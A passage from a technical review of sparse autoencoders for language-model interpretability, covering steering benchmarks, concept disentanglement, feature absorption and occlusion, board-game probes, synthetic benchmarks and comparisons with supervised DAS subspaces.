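Jørgensen and Hansen rightly call this a partial rebuttal. Their procedure starts from the latents that best match a tag, while AxBench starts from a sample of descriptions. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, so the tags are probably easier concepts, and LoRA might have gained from them too. But easier concepts don't fully explain the result, because on the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting was wide with the descriptions and almost disappeared with the tags.

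Jørgensen and Hansen's use of separate strengths probably doesn't explain the improvement. They say AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept. The output score probably doesn't explain it either, since the filter helped only modestly. That leaves the choice of latents and labels. Some SAE latents steer well towards the concept they detect, but AxBench's method often failed to find them.

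### Four concepts in every sentence

AxBench would not notice if steering towards science also made the text more cheerful, as long as the answer stayed fluent and relevant. Mueller, Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to detect such side effects. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four known concepts:

- voice: active or passive
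- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science.

The experimenters control how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together. They vary this correlation from 0 to 1 in the data used to train the autoencoders and probes, and leave the language model, Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B, unchanged. In the test sentences, the two values are uncorrelated. If most science sentences in the training data are positive, an autoencoder might learn a single latent for positive sentences about science, which would fail to activate on a negative sentence about a failed experiment.

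Mueller, Lee and colleagues trained SAEs of three designs: the original, top-k, and SpADE, which can capture concepts that no straight boundary separates. They also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and a newer kind of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts.

### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proposed training autoencoders on the difference between two activations instead of on the activations themselves. Suppose one text describes a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and another an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. The difference between their activations reflects the change in look, colour and texture. The shape and the object are the same in both, so they cancel out.

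If δ is the difference, a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) computes

s = Eδ + a

δ̂ = Ds + b

Training minimises the average of ‖δ − δ̂‖² while keeping the average of |s₁| + |s₂| + … below a fixed limit. There is no ReLU, so a latent can be negative when a concept decreases. The pairs need no labels, and several concepts may change at once.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal version of this method recovers the true concept directions, apart from their order and scale. An ordinary SAE has no such guarantee. A model may have far more concepts than dimensions, so an activation alone does not determine them all. The difference between two paired activations involves only the concepts that vary within pairs, and these may be few enough for their directions to be linearly independent, which the proof requires. The pairs must also be diverse enough that no two concepts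 always change together. The sparsest description of the differences then gives each concept its own latent.

The proof also assumes that the changes in a concept vary continuously and that the sparsity limit equals the true average number of changes. Tense in the grammar has only two values, past and present, so the guarantee does not strictly cover this experiment.

### Detecting concepts as they become correlated

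The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single latents detect the concepts. For each value, such as past tense, the experimenters find the latent whose activation correlates with it most strongly on the training sentences. They then calculate the correlation r between that latent and the value on the test sentences:

MCC = average of r(best latent for the value, value)

The score is an average, first over the values of each concept and then over the four concepts. A perfect set of latents scores 1. Mueller, Lee and colleagues built the supervised reference by training a probe for each value and using the probe's output in place of a latent.

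The probes did best by a wide margin in both models. Among the unsupervised methods, SSAEs were best on the main pair of concepts, science and positive sentiment, and top-k SAEs were best on past tense and passive voice. Probes and SpADE were fairly stable up to a correlation of 0.5. Above that, most methods, including the probes, got worse. SSAEs kept their score until the correlation reached 1, when the training data no longer contained examples that separate the two values.

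Public SAEs did about as well as the best ordinary SAEs trained on the grammar, and were much better at detecting the past tense. In the indirect object experiments, training on the task's own sentences greatly improved editing. Training on a large and varied collection of text seems to be good enough for detecting common concepts.

### One concept per latent, many latents per concept

A low MCC can mean that latents mix concepts or that concepts are spread over latents. To distinguish these, Mueller, Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the latents and measured how important each latent was for each concept. Two scores summarise the result:

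disentanglement of a latent = 1 − H(its importance, divided among the concepts)

completeness of a concept = 1 − H(its importance, divided among the latents)

H is the entropy, scaled to be 0 if the distribution is concentrated in one place and 1 if it is spread evenly. Suppose ten of a dictionary's 100 latents carry tense equally and nothing else. Each has a disentanglement score of 1, but the completeness score for tense is only 1 − log 10/log 100 = 0.5.

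The autoencoders in the experiment had high disentanglement and low completeness, so a latent tended to carry one concept, while each concept was spread over many latents. The accuracy of sparse probes kept rising noticeably until they could use at least ten latents. With SAEs of the original design, even 10–50 were not enough. However, around half of the latents in those SAEs were active at a time, so their results are weak evidence about the much sparser SAEs that researchers normally use.

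### Steering one concept and measuring the others

These scores suggest that changing a latent should affect only its own concept. To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues chose the latent with the highest gradient attribution for each value and set it to five times its maximum on the training data. They added the reconstruction error back and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept.

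Let Δ(i, j) be the size of the change in the log-probability of value j after steering with the latent for value i. Then

selectivity(i) = Δ(i, i) / sum of Δ(i, j) over the values j of other concepts

independence(i) = Δ(i, i) / sum of Δ(j, i) over the values j of other concepts

Selectivity is high if a latent affects little besides its own concept, and independence is high if the latents for other concepts have little effect on that concept. Neither score includes effects within a concept, because making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less negative. The table gives the means, with the highest single score in brackets. The number after each design is the correlation in its training data.

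| Model and score | Original, 0.1 | Original, 0.9 | Top-k, 0.1 | Top-k, 0.9 | SSAE, 0.1 | SSAE, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, selectivity | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) |
| Pythia-70M, independence | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) |
| Gemma-2-2B, selectivity | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) |
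| Gemma-2-2B, independence | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) |

Steering usually raised the intended concept but also changed others. A selectivity of 0.3 means the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect. This ratio overstates the problem because the sum covers seven to nine other values and counts a change in voice twice, once for active and once for passive. The average side effect would be a little under half the size of the intended one, which is still far from selective.

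Mueller, Lee and colleagues interpret the high maximum scores as evidence that at least one concept can be steered selectively. That interpretation is generous for most of the table, because even at a score of 1 the combined side effects are as large as the intended effect. Only the SSAE in Pythia-70M has a latent that scores clearly above 1. Steering was no less selective when the concepts were more strongly correlated in the training data, so correlation can't be the main cause of the side effects.

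The strength of the intervention may contribute to these results, because five times a latent's maximum is well outside its normal range. SSAEs are hard to compare with the others because they were trained on the last layer and the others on a middle one. The table also doesn't include a supervised direction, so it doesn't show how selective steering could be in these models.

### How effects can add up and still spill over

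Mueller, Lee and colleagues also steered with two latents at once. The change in a concept's log-odds nearly equaled the sum of the changes from steering with each latent alone (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). They conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces, a property they call disjointness, even though each latent affects several concepts.

A small invented model shows how both can be true. Its activation has two coordinates, x and y. Latent A raises x by 1 and latent B raises y by 1, so they act on separate axes. The rest of the model computes the log-odds of science as 3x + y and the log-odds of positive sentiment as x + 2y.

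| Change to the activation | Science | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +2 |
| A and B | +4 | +3 |
| A, minus half of B | +2.5 | 0 |

The effects of A and B add perfectly, yet each latent changes both concepts because later computations use both axes for both concepts. The bottom row shows that additive effects are useful because, if we know a latent's side effects, we can cancel them with another latent. This dictionary would count as entangled in a test of single latents, but a method that combines latents could still change the science concept alone.

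In this example, the effects would add up even if B moved the activation along (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with A's direction, because the log-odds are linear in x and y. Additivity therefore shows that the rest of the model responds almost linearly to these edits, but it doesn't by itself show that the latents use different subspaces. The slightly lower R² for the original SAE design in Gemma-2-2B does show that additivity isn't automatic.

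### Partial suppression

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Findings of EACL 2026). They tried to remove one concept from a model while preserving the others, and compared SAE latents with the model's own neurons. Their five datasets cover parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and types of encyclopedia entry.

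The analysis begins with how a unit's values differ between concepts. A neuron might be active for both sport and business news but take high values only for sport. The separability score is 0 if a unit's values have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. On the encyclopedia dataset, the average was 0.41 for neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 0.68 for an SAE with 65,000 latents. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because any unit that is active for only one concept scores 1, even if it is rarely active.

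Their method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), uses these distributions to decide how much to suppress each value. If p(x | c) is the density of value x for concept c, then

π(x) = p(x | target) / sum of p(x | c) over all concepts

new value = (1 − π(x)) · x

If a value is three times as typical of sport as of all the other topics together, π is 0.75 and APP keeps a quarter of the value. APP leaves values far from the target concept's average unchanged. Full masking sets the chosen units to zero regardless of their value.

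The score is the drop in the model's accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. These are results for Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with 65,000 latents, about 93 of them active at a time:

| Dataset | Neurons, APP | Latents, APP | Neurons, full masking | Latents, full masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| News topics | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
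| Emotions | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Named entities | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Across four SAEs, five datasets and two measures (accuracy and the model's confidence), APP worked better on latents than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Full masking worked better on latents in only 19 of 40. In this SAE, latents usually did better than neurons on accuracy but worse on confidence. APP also damaged the model's general ability to predict text much less than full masking did, and Fereidouni and colleagues found the same pattern in a DeepSeek-R1 model.

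### What the SAE has to beat

SAE latents do seem to have an advantage over neurons, but it depends on how the method handles the neurons. APP adjusts each unit separately, so when a concept's direction combines several neurons, adjusting them cannot remove that concept alone. An SAE can do better simply because one of its latents points closer to the concept's direction. In MIB, where a mask chose neurons jointly by the effect of swapping their values, neurons did at least as well as latents on average.

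Supervised methods can also find the diagonal, but Fereidouni and colleagues did not compare against any supervised direction. APP needs labelled examples to estimate the distributions, so they could have used the same labels to compute a difference of means or train a DAS subspace. AxBench suggests that such a direction would be a harder baseline. Difference of means steered better than SAE latents there, although bad latent descriptions may account for some of its lead. Latents can therefore be better than neurons for editing one at a time and still be worse than directions learned from labels.

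AxBench does not measure side effects on other concepts, and Mueller, Lee and colleagues measured them only for autoencoders. The best evidence that supervision can reduce these side effects is the high isolation score of multi-task DAS in RAVEL. That gain came from including the other attributes in the training loss, which neither difference of means nor an ordinary SAE does.

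## Tests on data and models whose variables are known

When an SAE scores badly on a language model, the model may not represent the variable in the way the experimenter assumed. Researchers can remove this doubt by generating the activations themselves, or reduce it by using a model trained on a board game, where the rules determine what the model has to track. Calculations on these simple cases also help explain the low scores by showing how an SAE can reach a low training loss with latents that don't match the variables.

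### When the penalty rewards combined latents

In the two-neuron model of cities, a dictionary with separate latents for continent and capital status reconstructs every city perfectly, and so does one with latents for combinations such as "European capital". The sparsity penalty is lower for the combined latents, √2 compared with 2.

With the combined latents, no mask can change only the continent of Paris when Osaka is the source. Only two latents differ between the two runs, the one for European capitals and the one for Asian cities that are not capitals, so a mask has four options:

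| Latents swapped | Resulting activation | City it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (√2, 0) | Paris |
| European capitals | (0, 0) | None |
| Asian cities that are not capitals | (0, 0) | None |
| Both | (−√2, 0) | Osaka |

None of these is the activation of an Asian capital, (0, −√2). Partial swaps fail too, because they give points on the line between Paris and Osaka. Swapping two latents would work if Tokyo were the source, but only because it would replace the whole activation. An experiment that measures only accuracy will therefore miss this problem if the source always shares the base's other attributes.

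The calculation assumes that the dictionary has enough latents for every combination of values. Ten two-valued variables have only 20 values but 1,024 combinations. In the indirect object task, the 216 names and two orders give 434 values and about 93,000 combinations. Every SAE that Makelov and colleagues trained had far too few latents to cover all of these combinations, though an SAE could still have latents for some of them.

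It also assumes that both variables are always present. Suppose instead that two independent features are each either absent or present with strength 1, with probabilities p and q, along perpendicular directions. Separate latents then cost p + q on average. A third latent for the two features together lowers this to

p + q − (2 − √2)pq

because the cost is √2 instead of 2 whenever both are present. If each feature is present half the time, the saving is 15%. If each is present 1% of the time, it is only 0.3%, and the extra latent takes up a place that another feature could use. For rare, independent features, there is almost no incentive to combine them.

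A top-k SAE has no such penalty. If it can activate two latents, separate latents reconstruct the cities perfectly, so combining them brings no benefit. If it can activate only one, it has to combine them.

### Features that imply other features

The incentive is stronger when one feature never occurs without another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a feature for the word implies a feature for the letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that this kind of hierarchy causes absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one that should also fire.

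One experiment trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. But when feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not fire if feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

The reason follows from a short calculation. Let the perpendicular unit vectors u and v be the directions of the general and specific features. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs parameterized by a number δ between 0 and 1. The general latent reads the activation along u − δv and adds u to the reconstruction, and the specific latent reads along v and adds v + δu.

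| Activation | General latent | Specific latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | u |
| u + v | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)u + v + δu = u + v |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average penalty is

P(u alone) + (2 − δ) · P(u and v together)

which falls as δ rises. At δ = 1, absorption is complete and the general latent is silent whenever the specific feature is present.

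The proof omits the usual constraint that decoder directions have length 1, which v + δu violates. With the constraint, the sparsity penalty for an activation with both features is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This falls from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1, the same two values as in the cities example, so absorption still reduces the penalty, but by less. The proof compares only SAEs in this family, so it does not establish that training must lead to absorption, though training on the artificial data does.

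Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, the two latents took these values on activations that contained both features:

| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

These numbers are consistent with a specific latent supplying about 0.78 of the general feature and the general latent supplying the rest. The general latent then underestimates its feature even when it fires. A weaker version of this pattern appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so the pattern doesn't require the specific feature to always imply the general one.

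### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task to look for absorption in real models. The prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. The variable is the first letter, which is known for every word. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the word, then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

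The tests covered GemmaScope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, and none matched the probes. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It has an F1 score of 0.81 and fires on most words beginning with S, but it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and anyone reading its strongest examples would probably describe it that way.

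Chanin and colleagues traced the missing letter to latent 1085 in three steps:

1. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is on its own words, so it adds about as much of the S direction.
2. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters far more than removing any other latent did.
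3. When they first removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The last step rules out the explanation that the model needs some other information about the word "short" in order to spell it.

This would also spoil an interchange intervention. If "dog" is the base and "short" the source, latent 6510 is off in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. The experimenter would have to swap latent 1085, which also carries anything else the SAE stores about the word. As with the combined city latents, this makes it hard to change only the intended variable, here the first letter.

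Splitting a letter across several latents can be harmless. For example, an SAE at layer 0 has one latent for words with a lowercase "l" and another for words with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detect this feature splitting by checking whether adding another latent to a sparse probe raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. A person can easily identify both latents and use them together. Absorption is harder to notice because the words on which a latent fails to fire look arbitrary.

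### Measuring absorption

To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues collected words that a letter's probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's main latents were silent. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the spelling than the rest and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is

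number of absorbed words / number of words the probe classifies correctly

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the original-design and top-k SAEs they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents.

The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses words where several latents jointly represent the letter and words where the main latent still fires weakly, as in partial absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so changes at the word itself have little effect.

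Later versions of the test relax some of these limits. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends it from letters to families of concepts and measures each latent's contribution along the probe direction instead of its effect on the output. It counts absorption as full when the main latents are off and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction. Because this version doesn't measure effects on the output, it doesn't depend on where the model later uses the letter, but it also doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed part. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is at least 0.4, so that a dictionary without any real letter latents doesn't distort the result.

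### Occlusion of the repeated name

An SAE can also miss one of two variables even when neither implies the other. In the indirect object task, the queries of the name mover head L10H0 encode both the name that occurs once (IO) and the repeated name (S). Removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on these queries learned latents for most IO names but few S names, which they call occlusion.

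They tried many settings before concluding that poor training was not to blame. The training set had 100,000 prompts, more than the number of possible combinations of names and orders, and the dictionaries had 1,024 to 8,192 latents. This table shows the share of names that had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5. Each range runs over the dictionary sizes:

| Penalty strength | IO names | S names |
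|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81–85% | 5–10% |
| 0.2 | 38–63% | 1–6% |
| 0.04 | 4–54% | 0% |

Even the smallest of these dictionaries has enough latents for one per name in each role, so a shortage of latents cannot be the reason.

To test whether the slightly greater length of the IO vectors was responsible, Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the IO vector from each activation:

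a(new) = a − α · u(IO)

They then trained new SAEs on the result. As α rose from 0 to 1, fewer IO names had a latent and steadily more S names did. The vectors for the S names had not changed, so the SAE could have learned these names from the start, but the stronger IO vectors prevented it.

The training loss suggests why a small difference in length could matter. Giving a feature of length ℓ its own latent lowers the loss by (ℓ − λ/2)² each time the feature occurs, provided that it overlaps with nothing else and ℓ is greater than λ/2. With λ = 1, the reduction is 6.25 for a feature of length 3, compared with 4 for one of length 2.5.

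Makelov and colleagues also tried to reproduce occlusion in artificial data. They gave each name two random vectors, one for each role, scaled them to the average lengths found in L10H0, and added pairs of them to make activations. When a latent needed an F1 score of 0.9 to count, SAEs easily learned latents for the longer vectors but had more trouble with the shorter ones. This difference shrank and then disappeared at lower thresholds, whereas SAEs trained on the real activations missed most S names even at a threshold of 0.5. Vector length thus explains only part of the effect.

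### Over-splitting of the order of the names

The order of the two names has only two values, so two latents could represent it. In the same queries, the SAEs often used ten or more latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with the same order, and these sets hardly overlapped. Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in the sets and call this over-splitting. Unlike the split between "l" and "L", over-splitting gives a person no way to tell the latents apart.

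SAEs trained from different random starting values, or on different prompts, produced order latents that resembled each other more than they would by chance, so random variation in training is not the whole cause.

An artificial example shows how splitting can lower the loss. The data form two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ:

x = ±μ + noise

The centres have length 2, and the noise has variance 1 in every dimension. More than 95% of the points lie closer to their own centre than to the other, so the variable is easy to read. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards each centre. Makelov and colleagues compared the best SAE of this kind with one with 1,000 latents in random directions drawn from the same two clouds. With a suitable scale, the random SAE had a lower total loss at every penalty strength where the two-latent SAE was still active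 on more than a tiny fraction of the points. The SAEs they trained with many latents also used many of them.

More training data would not change this, because the estimate already describes the loss over unlimited data. The cause is probably the noise, which accounts for 100 of the points' average squared length of 104, while the variable accounts for only 4. An SAE with many latents can reconstruct some of the noise, but the two-latent SAE cannot. Because the noise in this example is extreme, the result shows that over-splitting can be optimal for the training loss, but not that it is optimal in L10H0.

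Over-splitting damages control less than a dictionary of latents that combine variables, because a mask could still change the order of the names by swapping all the order latents together. Over-splitting mainly hurts results on tests that allow only a few changes or look for a single latent per value.

### Board states in chess and Othello

With artificial data, the experimenter knows every variable, but the data may not resemble what a trained model represents. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) instead uses trained models in a setting where the variables are still known, board games. It studies two small GPT models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Both models receive only lists of moves, never the board. To predict legal moves,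 they have to compute where the pieces are, and the chess model's predictions are legal 99.8% of the time.

The variables are statements such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of them, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128. The models tend to represent pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as white or black. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before White's move, where the two descriptions agree.

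They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers, and scored them in two ways. Coverage measures how well single latents match the variables. It is the highest F1 score that any latent reaches for each variable, averaged over the variables. A latent counts as active if it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum value.

Board reconstruction lets latents work together:

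1. On 1,000 training games, find every latent that indicates a piece on a square with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that piece on that square whenever at least one of its latents is active.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one, calculate the F1 score, and average over all boards.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 score is 0.18, even though the ten latents together detect the knight perfectly.

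These are the best scores for each method:

| Game and score | Linear probe | SAE on the trained model | SAE on an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Probes can read almost the entire position from the activations. The SAE's latents also contain most of it, especially in Othello, but there is rarely one latent for each piece on each square. The grammar experiment by Mueller, Lee and colleagues had a similar result, with each concept spread over many latents.

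The untrained models are a better control here than in SAEBench, where an SAE on a random model reached a high TPP score, probably from the words in the text alone. A list of chess moves doesn't state where every piece now stands, so an SAE can hardly score well on this test unless the model has computed the position.

SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on both scores than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures, sparsity and loss recovered.

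The board-game experiment measures only detection, since Karvonen and colleagues did not change any latents. Neel Nanda had already found linear representations of the Othello board that an experimenter can edit, which is separate evidence that the model uses the board state. A next step would be to swap the SAE latents that represent one square and check whether the model's legal moves change as the rules require.

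### Synthetic benchmarks

Small synthetic tests can distinguish SAE designs. Korznikov and colleagues tested several on data with 3,200 known directions. When the directions were equally frequent, the top-k SAE recovered nearly all of them. Batch top-k, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, despite explaining 67–73% of the variance. The top-k SAE's success shows that an SAE can learn these directions from the data.

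A direction that an SAE has recovered may still be useless for monitoring. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this in a toy model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained SAE with 128 latents, 2 of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a deliberately degraded SAE, this was true of 17. Some of these cases arise because the toy model stores two features in opposite directions. The matching score ignores signs, so a latent for one feature also counts as a match for its opposite, even though it cannot take the negative values needed to represent it. Bal also found one such inert latent among seven matches in a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, but seven matches are too few to estimate how common these latents are in real models.

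*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is the best designed of the recent synthetic benchmarks because it combines several complications that smaller tests usually include separately. Its standard version has 16,384 features, which overlap, occur together more or less often than chance, and form hierarchies of the kind that cause absorption. The experimenter knows every feature's direction and when it is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to show whether a new SAE design is an improvement.

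Artificial data are useful only if SAEs behave on them as they do on language models. In SynthSAEBench, as in language models, good reconstruction does not guarantee good latents, probes on latents perform poorly, and the number of active latents determines the balance between precision and recall.

The benchmark also exposed a new problem with matching pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly choose the latent that best matches what remains of the activation. These SAEs improved their reconstruction by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features. An experimenter who looked only at reconstruction on a real language model would have mistaken this for progress.

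*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether SAE benchmark scores are reliable. It compares 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million samples. It also includes three damaged SAEs and a perfect dictionary, whose latents have the exact directions and values of the first 4,096 features. A reliable score should put the perfect dictionary at the top and the damaged SAEs near the bottom.

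Two of the damaged SAEs have random weights. One of these has thresholds that keep about 25 latents active at a time, as in the normal SAE it replaces, so sparsity alone cannot distinguish it from the normal one. The third damaged SAE keeps a trained encoder but shuffles the decoder directions among the latents. Its latents still fire on the right inputs, so a test that uses only their values cannot detect the damage. Reconstructing an activation or editing a feature would reveal it, because each latent now adds another latent's direction.

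## Whether supervised variables are a fair reference

With artificial data, an experimenter can compare an SAE's latents with the features that generated the data, but no list of true features is available for a language model. Instead, people choose the variables in RAVEL and MIB, and an optimisation finds the DAS subspaces used as upper references. A low score is therefore evidence against an SAE only to the extent that we can trust the variable and the reference.

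### Attributes chosen by people

A language model may not use the same concepts as the people who test it. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues point out in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that methods relying on labels favour simple concepts that people know how to annotate, such as tense, pronoun use or language. An SAE may also split a concept that the tester treats as a single unit. For example, it could break "Einstein" down into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Each of these makes sense, but a test for a single Einstein latent would count the result as a failure.

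Suppose a model stores regions instead of continents, and Europe has three regions with equal numbers of cities. An SAE with a perfect latent for each region has an F1 score of only 0.5 for "is in Europe", because its best latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third. But if a mask can choose several latents, swapping all the region latents from Tokyo into Paris would change the answer about the continent to "Asia", as required. The choice of categories therefore matters a lot in tests of single latents and less in tests that use masks.

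The best argument for using human-chosen attributes as a reference is that they must pass a test themselves. If edits made with a DAS subspace or a supervised dictionary change the intended answer on new inputs and leave other answers alone, the variable is at least available in the model in a form that an experimenter can use. Some plausible descriptions fail this test, as the dictionary of first, second and third names did in the indirect object task.

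Passing the test does not prove that the model uses the variable as a unit. For example, in the model with regions, DAS could find a subspace that controls the continent perfectly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formally draws a similar distinction. A low-level model, such as a neural network, may agree with a high-level causal model under all corresponding interventions, but this agreement does not determine where the low-level model represents each variable. A stricter definition also assigns each high-level variable its own non-overlapping group of low-level variables.

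To judge an SAE, it is often enough to know that the model allows an edit, even without knowing which units the model uses. If DAS can change a city's country without changing its other attributes, and no selection of latents can, the SAE is missing that edit. Showing that the SAE misrepresents the model would take more evidence.

### Training on the measure being reported

DAS optimizes the measure used to score the test, while an SAE's dictionary is usually trained before anyone chooses the variable. Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

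| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Which method should I use for a variable I can name? | Every method that can use the same labels, including DAS |
| Does the SAE contain this variable? | The best selection of latents against random latents, and against neurons chosen in the same way |
| Can the SAE reveal a variable nobody has named? | Known variables that played no part in training the SAE, as a sample |

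For someone who wants to change which country a model associates with a city, training DAS on that objective is simply an advantage. Choosing the right SAE latents also takes labels, and the same labels could train DAS.

The gap between the SAE and DAS is harder to interpret as a measure of what the SAE contains, because DAS has many more free parameters to fit to the task. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, DAS uses more than half a million free parameters to define a subspace with one-eighth as many dimensions, while a mask over 16,000 SAE latents has only 16,000. Some of the gap may therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than the SAE's dictionary.

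The unequal training of DAS cannot explain two earlier results. In MIB, the masks over neurons and over latents had the same training objective, and the neurons did at least as well as the latents on average. In the indirect object task, the supervised dictionary was not trained on the effects of edits, yet it gave far better control than SAEs trained on general text.

SAEs are meant to discover variables, which DAS cannot do because it needs a hypothesis first. None of these experiments directly tests whether SAEs find unknown variables, but the results on known variables provide indirect evidence. If a dictionary misses several variables that the model clearly uses, we have less reason to expect it to contain the ones we haven't thought of. The known variables tested are biased towards those that are easy to label, so an SAE could do better or worse on the rest.

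Discovery with an SAE also takes work after training. Goyal and colleagues note that someone has to interpret the latents and then find out which affect the model's behaviour. Christopher Potts, one of the developers of DAS, doubts that the search is as open-ended as its supporters suggest. The dictionary has a fixed size, and if a concept is missing from it, we can't tell from the SAE whether the model lacks the concept too. Potts adds that training an SAE on selected data, as in the indirect object experiments, is a form of supervision.

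### A pathway that is normally silent

A swap can produce the right answer by a route that the model does not use on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur when a learned direction is the sum of two others:

- a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between inputs but which later computations ignore
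- a dormant direction, along which activations hardly differ but which would affect the output if they did

Swapping along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect. But swapping along their sum takes the difference in the disconnected direction and adds half of it to the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the swaps have these effects:

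| What the swap replaces | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the bottom row, the coordinate rises from 1/√2 to 5/√2, which adds 2 to each of the first two units. The second unit, which is zero on every normal input, now adds 4 to the output. The swap passes the test perfectly even though h₃ has not changed.

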